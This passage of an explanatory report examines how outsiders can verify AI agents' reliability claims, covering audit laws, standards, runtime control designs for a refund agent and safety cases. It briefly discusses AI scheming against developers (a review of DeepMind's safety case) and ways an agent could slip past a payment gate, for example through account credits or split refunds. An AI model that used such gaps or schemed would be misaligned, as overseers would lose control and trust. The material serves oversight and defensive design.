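The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would check. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the dates, as calling the accord nonbinding. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep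 its promise by hiring a firm that helped build its controls.

### State laws on outside audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Its governor signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Affiliates' revenue counts towards that threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines affiliates by common control, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

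Each year, an independent auditor must examine whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal compliance controls. The auditor's report must explain every deviation. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

Much of the audit will cover a safety framework that the developer writes itself. The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law lists the topics but lets the developer set the thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds could comply fully. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, and $3 million for later ones.

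California and New York regulate the same developers but have no equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California has started to regulate auditors. The Transparency Coalition describes two measures from 2026. One asks a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit, so a Californian shop's checker might need to register. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licences for auditors and recommend a law.

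Congress may eventually act too. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on independent verification.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating a reliability figure. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use.

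For most of the listed uses, though, the provider assesses its own compliance. Outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems and products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Authorities can investigate later, but in most cases no outsider has to confirm the declared accuracy before the product goes on sale. The logging duty doesn't require the hash chains or outside anchors that would let others detect a rewritten log.

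The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers should confirm the date in the Act's current consolidated text. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because approving product returns isn't among the listed uses.

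### Standards and accreditation

A checker can also work to a voluntary standard, though these standards cover very different things. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible and how it reviews risks. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate shows that the organisation has such a management system. A vendor could hold one even if its agent failed on 5% of refunds, provided the vendor had a process for noticing and responding to the failures.

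SOC 2 is a report by accountants on a company's controls, mainly for security and related matters. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants now offers it together with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Desai reports that the combination includes quarterly technical tests of the agent. These tests are more useful to the shop than a document review, but they may not use the shop's mix of requests or its definition of failure.

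AEF-1 covers the terms on which an evaluator works, and the AI Evaluator Forum cites it as an example for others. Its early adopters include the evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

The most relevant standard for a numerical claim may be ISO/IEC 17025, an older standard from outside AI. It applies to testing laboratories of every kind and requires them to validate their methods and evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. A national accreditation body checks that they do. Accreditation covers only particular kinds of test, so accreditation to test batteries is not evidence that a laboratory can grade how an AI system handles refunds.

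| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Must an outsider check a reliability figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside assessment of safety controls | No |
| Illinois law | Audits from January 2028 | An audit of compliance and internal controls | No |
| California's measures | Enacted | Standards and a register for auditors | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with a proposed delay | Logs and a declared level of accuracy | Only for some products |
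| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | A management system for AI | No |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Voluntary | A review of controls and tests of the agent | Not necessarily the vendor's own figure |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Voluntary | Competent testing with stated uncertainty | Only if a customer orders that test |

Nearly all of these concern whether a process exists or works. Deceptive advertising law deals more directly with a false figure such as "99.9%", as the Workado order and the Texas settlement with Pieces show, but regulators usually enforce it after customers have bought the product.

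The shop therefore has to secure its own check through the contract, which should give it the right to test each release with a checker of its choice, on the configuration it uses, and to share the results with other customers. The contract also needs to say what happens if the test contradicts the advertised figure. The shop might get a refund of its fees, or the right to leave without penalty if the lower limit of the measured failure rate is above 0.1%. The nine failures would have met that condition, since the lower limit of their rate was 0.14%.

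## How the proposed designs compare

Voting, policy gates, formal proof and tamper-evident records deal with different failures and depend on different assumptions, so the shop has to decide which kind of system to buy.

| | Voting | Policy gate | Formal proof | Tamper-evident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | The model's most frequent answer usually wins | No action that goes through the gate breaks a written rule | An approved answer follows from the formal rules | An outsider can detect later changes |
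| Assumption | The right answer is the most frequent one at every step | The gate has true facts, and the agent has no other route | The translation into logic is right | The recorder received the true event, and an outsider holds the root |
| Failures it leaves | Errors that most runs share | Bad actions that no rule forbids | Mistranslated rules and false premises | All of them, because it only records |
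| Cost | Three or more model calls per step | Milliseconds per action, and some lost tasks | 5 to 15 seconds per check, with most correct answers unconfirmed | About 0.05 milliseconds and 500 bytes per event |
| Best published figure | 1,048,575 steps without an error (MAKER) | Successful attacks cut from 31.5% to 0.64% (SecureClaw) | 1.8% of wrong answers passed (Amazon's service) | Every forked log detected (Agent Flight Recorder) |
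| What an outsider could repeat | The whole run, because the puzzle's answers are known | The attack tests, because the benchmark is public | A test with new questions, but not the original one | The hash calculation for any entry |

These figures count puzzle moves, attacks, wrong answers and altered logs, not failed refund requests, so a vendor who quotes one of them for the refund agent is citing a result for a different unit of work. MAKER's figure is the easiest to quote, but it comes from the task least like the shop's.

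Most builders will want several of these parts together. Five proposals combine them into complete systems. We can compare how each would handle a customer's request for a $260 refund on a coffee machine that arrived broken.

### Checks before the money goes out

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design for controlling what an agent does with delegated authority. One of its five components, the reasoning plane, decides whether each action may go ahead. The other four carry out the decision through systems that most companies already have: the network, the identity service, the agent's computer and the data stores. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the final record. It can allow, block, pause, change, postpone or reverse an action, pass it to a person, or reduce the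 agent's permissions.

For the coffee machine, the agent plans to find the order, check the policy and pay. The reasoning plane approves the plan, limits the search to this customer's orders, and checks the choice of tool and the amount. Just before the payment, it passes the request to staff. If they agree, the payment goes through, and the system seals a signed record of these decisions.

The running total in the shop's gate keeps the agent from splitting a large refund into smaller ones, but Tallam points out that a support agent could reach the same sum through account credits. Tallam would therefore require approval whenever an action uses the power to pay out money, whichever tool the agent chooses. Taken literally, this rule would also send every $40 refund to staff for approval. A shop that wants to exempt small refunds would have to include credits and gift cards in the running total.

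Permissions shrink when one agent passes work to another. If n parties form a chain of delegation, the last one can use only

K* = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

where each K is one party's set of permissions and ∩ keeps only what all of them share. Suppose the refund agent may read orders and pay refunds, and it gives a subtask to a stock agent that may read orders and update stock. During that subtask, the stock agent can only read orders.

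Tallam wrote code for the decision-making core and tested it with a simulated agent. The core computed the right permissions for all 5,000 random chains of delegation and took 5 to 15 microseconds per decision on average. These results show that the core is fast and follows its specification, but they don't measure how many bad refunds it would stop. Tallam leaves a test on a live benchmark to future work. The design needs agent software that exposes all seven points. Nearly all agent software lets another program inspect a tool call, but little of it exposes the plan.

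Tallam argues that controls like these can make agents more useful overall, because a bank won't deploy an agent without them. To show that the controls reduce performance only modestly, Tallam cites an early result in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Later CaMeL tests found much larger drops with some models. The argument is also weaker for an organization that would deploy the agent without the controls.

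*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) goes further and proposes a design, Institutional Attestation, that takes away the agent's power to pay. The design is inspired by how a doctor prescribes a controlled drug. The doctor's reasoning is private, but the prescription requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source.

The refund agent would propose a $260 refund to a central hub, which would reply with a unique number and a list of the evidence it needs. The agent would then collect signed statements, perhaps from the order system, the identity service and a member of staff. Each statement would have an expiry time and include the number so that nobody could reuse it for another refund. The hub would check the signatures, apply a fixed policy, and either pay or issue a narrow permit. It would block the refund if any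 statement were missing.

The agent can't forge this evidence because it doesn't have the signing keys. But the hub would accept a wrong price if the order system had signed it. Salfeld-Nebgen also assumes that the sources are independent. If the shop runs all of them, an outsider has to trust the shop. A statement from the courier that the machine came back would therefore be stronger evidence.

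Facts can change after a source has signed them. If a signed statement that an order has no earlier refund stays valid for five minutes, two refund requests made in that time could both succeed. The hub could prevent this by checking again just before it pays.

Three statements per refund would mean 3,000 a day. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the overhead may be disproportionate for routine work, so the shop might use this method only for large refunds. A proof of concept has been public since May 2026, but the paper reports no measurements.

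Both designs fail if the enforcement code has a bug. *Containment Verification* addresses this by applying formal proof to that code instead of to the model's answers. It assumes the AI could output any action and proves that the surrounding software enforces its policy in every case. For the refund agent, such a proof could establish that no output leads to a refund larger than the recorded price. Nobody has to translate the model's prose into logic, which is the weakest step in checking answers by proof. However, the method covers only properties that the software can enforce at its boundary, such as the refund amount, so it can't establish that the coffee machine was broken.

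### Checks that may come after the payment

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) aims to detect an agent's misbehaviour quickly rather than estimate how likely it is. The system starts with a written specification of what the agent may do. Each tool call passes through software that signs a receipt and adds it to a log. Small auditing programs, which combine fixed rules with statistical and language models, read the log and score how well the agent's actions fit the specification. A low score triggers a request for the agent to justify its choice, and a controller can then cut off its tools.

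If the agent paid the $260 without staff approval, the auditors would probably flag it. But they work alongside the agent and don't hold up each call, so the money may already be gone unless the specification requires a challenge before large payments. In Gupta's tests, detection took 11.9 seconds on average and the response another 9.2, which is quick enough to stop a series of bad refunds but not the first one. The receipts also contain only hashes of the inputs and results, so the shop would have to store the amount somewhere else for an auditor to read it.

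The results come from 150 test episodes, but the figures in the text and table don't match. The response time is about six seconds in the text and 9.2 seconds in the table, and the false-alarm rate is below 7% in the text and 9% in the table. The text also reports a 12.4% improvement in detection time over ordinary log monitoring, but the times in the table, 21.8 and 11.9 seconds, work out to a 45% improvement. A buyer can't rely on any of these figures until Gupta explains the differences. The false alarms matter most for the shop, because a rate of 9% per request would mean about 90 a day.

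### Two blueprints by independent researchers

*Architecting Trust* describes the Generalized Comprehensible Configurable Adaptive Cognitive Structure (G-CCACS), a design meant to build accountability into AI for fields such as medicine, law and public policy. The design includes permanent records of how the system reached each belief, ethical rules with a procedure for escalating conflicts to people, a staged check of the evidence, and formal proof for the most critical rules.

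For the refund, the system would record the belief that the coffee machine arrived broken, along with the evidence for it. It would then grade that belief with a Causal Fidelity Score. *How to Build AI You Can Actually Trust Like a Medical Team*, a post about the design's precursor, gives the formula:

score = (causal coherence × evidence weight) / (opacity penalty + 1)

If an assessor chose 0.9 for coherence, 0.8 for evidence and 0.2 for opacity, the score would be 0.6, and a threshold would determine whether the refund went ahead or was referred to staff. A second assessor who chose the same values for coherence and evidence but 0.8 for opacity would get 0.4. The post gives a cancer-detection model a score of 0.92, but someone would have to test whether such scores distinguish right conclusions from wrong ones.

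Another measure in G-CCACS tracks how much the system's surroundings have changed. If damage disputes tripled after Christmas, the system would require stronger evidence before acting. This idea seems useful even without the rest of the design, and the shop could try it on last year's requests. *Architecting Trust* presents G-CCACS as a concept still to be built and tested.

*SEVERANT*, a 2026 funding request by Jooste, proposes a system kept safe by its structure rather than its training. One of its seven layers holds ethical rules that Jooste checked in the proof language Lean and plans to store in memory that no software can rewrite. A later request, also titled *SEVERANT*, revises the design so that two reasoning layers construct the safety verdict independently. This is meant to prevent an attacker who compromises one of them from producing a false verdict.

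A refund message would enter through an input/output layer. A world model would simulate the payment while another layer reasoned about the request, and a bridge layer would reconcile their results. The safety layer would evaluate the decision, but a mistaken refund could still pass because an ethical rule doesn't specify the return period for a coffee machine.

The earlier request described a working prototype and a complete set of proofs. In the later one, the system is still untrained and some proofs about the safety layer are unfinished, perhaps because of the redesign. The safety rules pass all 41 test scenarios, but the same person wrote both. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real cases, 41 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%. The later request openly acknowledges this and invites outside experts to review the work.

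### Untested and refuted designs

| Proposal | Goal | Code | Measurements | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-Plane | Limit delegated authority | Decision-making core | Permissions, speed and log deletions, all simulated | None reported |
| Institutional Attestation | Require evidence before high-stakes actions | Public proof of concept | None reported | None reported |
| Verifiability-First Agents | Detect misbehaviour quickly | Test system | 150 episodes, with inconsistent figures | None reported |
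| G-CCACS | Build in accountability | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| SEVERANT | Make safety structural | Compiler for its rule language | 41 scenarios by the designer | None yet |

None of these designs has been independently tested, whereas published results contradicted Workado's advertised accuracy. An untested design shouldn't count as evidence for a vendor's reliability figure, though it may still be worth building.

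Some of these designs are easier to refute than others. A single case of an agent using a permission outside its chain of delegation would disprove a central claim of the Five-Plane design. A false verdict obtained by compromising one reasoning layer would do the same for SEVERANT. G-CCACS doesn't yet make a claim that precise, so its supporters could blame a bad result on the implementation.

### Why the success rates of layers don't multiply

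All five proposals use several layers of protection. The layers' combined benefit depends on whether they miss the same failures, so vendors who multiply the layers' success rates may overstate reliability. Suppose 2% of refund requests would fail without any checks, and the shop adds two checks that each catch 90% of failures. If the checks miss failures independently, 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02%, of requests still fail. If they miss exactly the same failures, the second check adds nothing and 0.2% still fail. The shop would have one failure every five days in the first case and two a day in the second, so it would meet its target of fewer than one a day only in the first.

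The general formula is

failures left = f × m × s

where f is the failure rate without checks, m is the share of failures that the first check misses, and s is the share of those misses that the second check misses too. A vendor who multiplies the two advertised rates has assumed that s equals the second check's overall miss rate.

This is often wrong even if the checks share no code. Suppose both checks catch all of the easy failures, which make up 80% of the total, and each has an even chance of catching a hard one. Each check then catches 90% of failures overall. But the first check misses only hard failures, and the second misses half of those, so 0.1% of requests still fail, which is five times the figure that multiplication gives.

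Tallam's log test shows the same effect. Tallam deleted one random entry from each of 2,000 logs, and a plain hash chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions. The 11.8% it missed were all deletions of the last entry. A second hash chain on the same log would miss the same deletions, so the miss rate would stay at 11.8% instead of falling to the 1.4% expected if the two chains failed independently. When Tallam also kept signed statements of the chain's latest code, the system detected all 2,000 deletions, because this check doesn't share the chain's weakness.

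A buyer also cannot add up what each part contributes. When Gupta removed the auditors, the receipts and the challenges one at a time, detection slowed by 9.8, 13.4 and 7.1 seconds respectively. These add up to 30.3 seconds, but detection was only 23.5 seconds faster with the complete system than with no verification. The parts overlap because the auditors read the receipts.

The same caution applies to SEVERANT's two verdicts. Even if an attacker who controls one layer can't influence the other, both layers could misinterpret the same message. A builder therefore has to test whether the layers' errors are independent, as well as whether the layers resist tampering.

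The shop can measure the overlap by planting 200 realistic errors and running both checks on every one, including those the first check catches. Suppose the first check misses 20 and the second catches 18 of those. The 95% interval for the share of such misses that the second check catches is then about 68% to 99%. This would be encouraging evidence, because if the first check really misses 10% of failures, the second needs to catch just over half of those to meet the target.

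### Safety cases

The shop might have a random sample of requests, a proof about the gate's code, a comparison of software fingerprints and bank statements. No formula combines these into one figure. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power instead use a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a main claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence.

Suppose the main claim is that release 14 can pay refunds of up to $200 without review. The safety case might include these parts.

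| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 requests in 1,000 fail | The outside test that found 9 failures in 3,000 | The answer key repeats mistakes by staff |
| No refund exceeds the price paid | A proof about the gate's code | The order database has the wrong price |
| The tested release is the one in use | Matching fingerprints | The fingerprint leaves out the provider's model |
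| The shop finds and corrects wrong refunds | Bank records and customer receipts | Customers with wrongly refused claims give up |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the arguments and evidence that safety cases use. For example, it separates evidence about how a model behaves in tests from evidence that explains how the model produces that behaviour. This helps readers see when a case has plenty of one kind of evidence and none of another, as when a shop has ten successful tests of the gate but no evidence about the order database.

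The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe and therefore collect only supporting evidence. A team that wants to launch soon can write a long, tidy argument without looking for evidence that would refute it. The structure may even make a weak case more persuasive, because every section is filled in.

The usual remedy is to make authors list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. In one approach, eliminative argumentation, confidence grows as the authors deal with these doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) studies 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each defeater has to include the flaw, the claim it affects and why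 it matters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to describe and manage defeaters.

For the refund agent, a defeater might be that the answer key is faulty, which would affect the claimed failure rate because errors shared by the agent and the staff would count as successes. The shop could respond by having someone else regrade a sample. Listing doubts only partly helps if the authors choose them, since they may pick ones they can easily answer. AI can supply more doubts, but 171 trivial ones would be less useful than one serious one.

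Researchers also differ over how to treat remaining doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds a "negative account" to a safety case, with a table of defeaters. One defeater is that an AI might use strategies no human would, so comparing it with human ability could understate the risk. The paper leaves this defeater open and treats open defeaters as signs that a case needs more evidence or argument, not as proof that it will fail.

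*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is stricter. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, or covertly work against its developers. DeepMind had identified important defeaters itself but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers object that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unmitigated. They would allow some doubts to remain, but only after someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk.

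The stricter rule seems better for deciding whether to launch, and the looser one for a draft. The shop could start writing its case before the doubt about the answer key is resolved, but it shouldn't let the agent pay refunds alone until someone has estimated how many errors the key might hide. The DeepMind reviewers also recommend that outsiders judge the remaining risk and identify the weakest parts of a case before they read the developer's view. This takes little effort and makes the developer's confidence less likely to influence the reviewers.

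### Which design suits which task

Voting suits exact, repeatable steps with one short correct answer, such as copying a total from an invoice or assigning a complaint to a category. If someone can write the procedure as ordinary code, the code will be cheaper and more reliable than voting.

A policy gate suits actions governed by written rules, such as payments, bookings, deletions and access to files. Signed evidence from separate sources may justify the extra delay for rare, irreversible actions. A short rule that protects a lot of money is also a good candidate for formal proof.

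Formal proof works well for questions about fixed policies with definite terms, such as whether an employee with two years' service qualifies for a certain type of leave, but poorly for vague terms like "reasonable wear". A busy shop could avoid many of the delays and unconfirmed answers by proving a hundred standard replies once instead of checking every new message. The agent might still choose the wrong reply, so the shop would have to test that choice separately.

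Open-ended work, such as researching a market or negotiating with a supplier, has no single right answer to vote on and no complete set of rules, so none of the four designs can support a claim of 99.9% reliability for it. Software development is partly an exception, because tests can reject many bad programs automatically. The builder can still limit the damage from errors with a spending cap, narrow permissions, and a person who reviews the result before it goes out. For most open-ended work, an outsider can check that an agent can't spend more than $500 or delete a file, but usually can't check that it gives good advice 99.9% of the time.

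Tamper-evident records suit any of these tasks if someone may later dispute what happened. They matter most when the system's owner would benefit from altering them.

The refund agent does all four kinds of work. Ordinary code should calculate the amount, and a gate should control the payment. The agent can explain most decisions with standard replies that someone has checked against the policy. A dispute over whether a coffee machine broke in the post or in the customer's kitchen is open-ended, so the shop should leave it to staff, at least until tests on the shop's own disputes show that the agent handles them as well as staff do.
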